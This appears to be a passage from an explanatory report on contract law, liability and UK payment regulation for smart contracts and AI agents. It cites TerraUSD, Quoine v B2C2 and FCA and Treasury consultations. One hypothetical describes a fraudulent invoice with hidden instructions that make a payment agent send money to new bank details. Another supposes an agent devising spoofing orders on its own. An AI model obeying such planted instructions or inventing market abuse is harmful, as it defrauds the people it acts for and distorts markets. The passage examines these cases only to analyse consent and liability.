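A contract can also ruin people when its code works as intended. TerraUSD was a cryptocurrency meant to stay at $1. Its holders could always exchange one unit for $1 worth of a second currency, Luna, which the system created as needed. In May 2022, so many holders made this exchange that the supply of Luna grew enormously and its price collapsed. The two currencies lost about $40 billion in value. A supervisor could have learned from the code what each holder was entitled to, but not how many would ask for it on the same day.

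Terms that a computer can run determine what a contract pays in each situation. Their main limit is that they don't show how likely each situation is or how people or agents will react to it, because that depends on things outside the contract. The SEC's program would have had the same limit, since a user who assumed that house prices could only rise would have got a reassuring answer.

If contracts can be written in unrestricted code, even their terms can be unpredictable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An authority can avoid this problem by accepting only contracts written in a simpler language whose programs always finish, though this somewhat limits what the contracts can do.

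### Who is bound when an agent agrees

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. The law generally treats its actions as those of the person or firm that uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Robinhood's conditions similarly treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, according to lawyers on LexBlog.

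Mistakes are harder to deal with. In 2017, a technical fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Since the program had no knowledge of its own, the judges asked what its programmer had known, and found that he had not written it to take advantage of someone else's mistake.

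That approach suited a program that always gave the same response to the same inputs, but it is less suited to a language model. A customer who types "get me a good price" may have no idea what terms the agent will propose, so a court can learn very little from the customer's state of mind.

The same difficulty arises with market abuse. American commodities law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. The lawyers on LexBlog point out that if an agent works out this tactic for itself, it is unclear whether anyone had the required intent. Regulators have held firms responsible for their trading algorithms before, but those algorithms followed rules that people wrote.

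### Consent and disputes in payments

Payments raise these questions more often because they are frequent and hard to reverse. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

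British law offers the business two ways to get its money back, but neither clearly covers this case. A bank must refund a payment the customer did not authorise. But customers can give consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it put the agent in charge of invoices. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster. But those rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived only the software.

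HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that Britain's payment rules are older than AI agents and may not suit them. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, and how the rules should adapt to smart contracts, such as one that pays a supplier as soon as the buyer signs for the goods. It proposes no answers to its questions about agents, and any changes will need secondary legislation. Responses were due by 6 October, according to Linklaters, a law firm.

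Meanwhile, firms have to make their own decisions. In November the FCA told them to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities that would bring. The FCA plans a broader framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

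Technology companies have started to build records of consent into payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" that state what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. If a payment is disputed, the bank and the customer can check it against the mandate instead of arguing about what the customer meant.

How much this helps depends on how narrow the mandate is. If the business in RUSI's example had only allowed its agent to "pay invoices", the signed record would help the bank contest a refund. If the business had allowed payments only to existing suppliers, using bank details it had already verified, the payment to the fraudster would clearly have been outside its consent, and it would have a strong claim to a refund. Ordinary software could probably have blocked the payment under that rule. The owner would have to approve new bank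 details by hand whenever a supplier changed banks, but that is little extra work, and the owner, the bank and the supervisor could all understand the rule.
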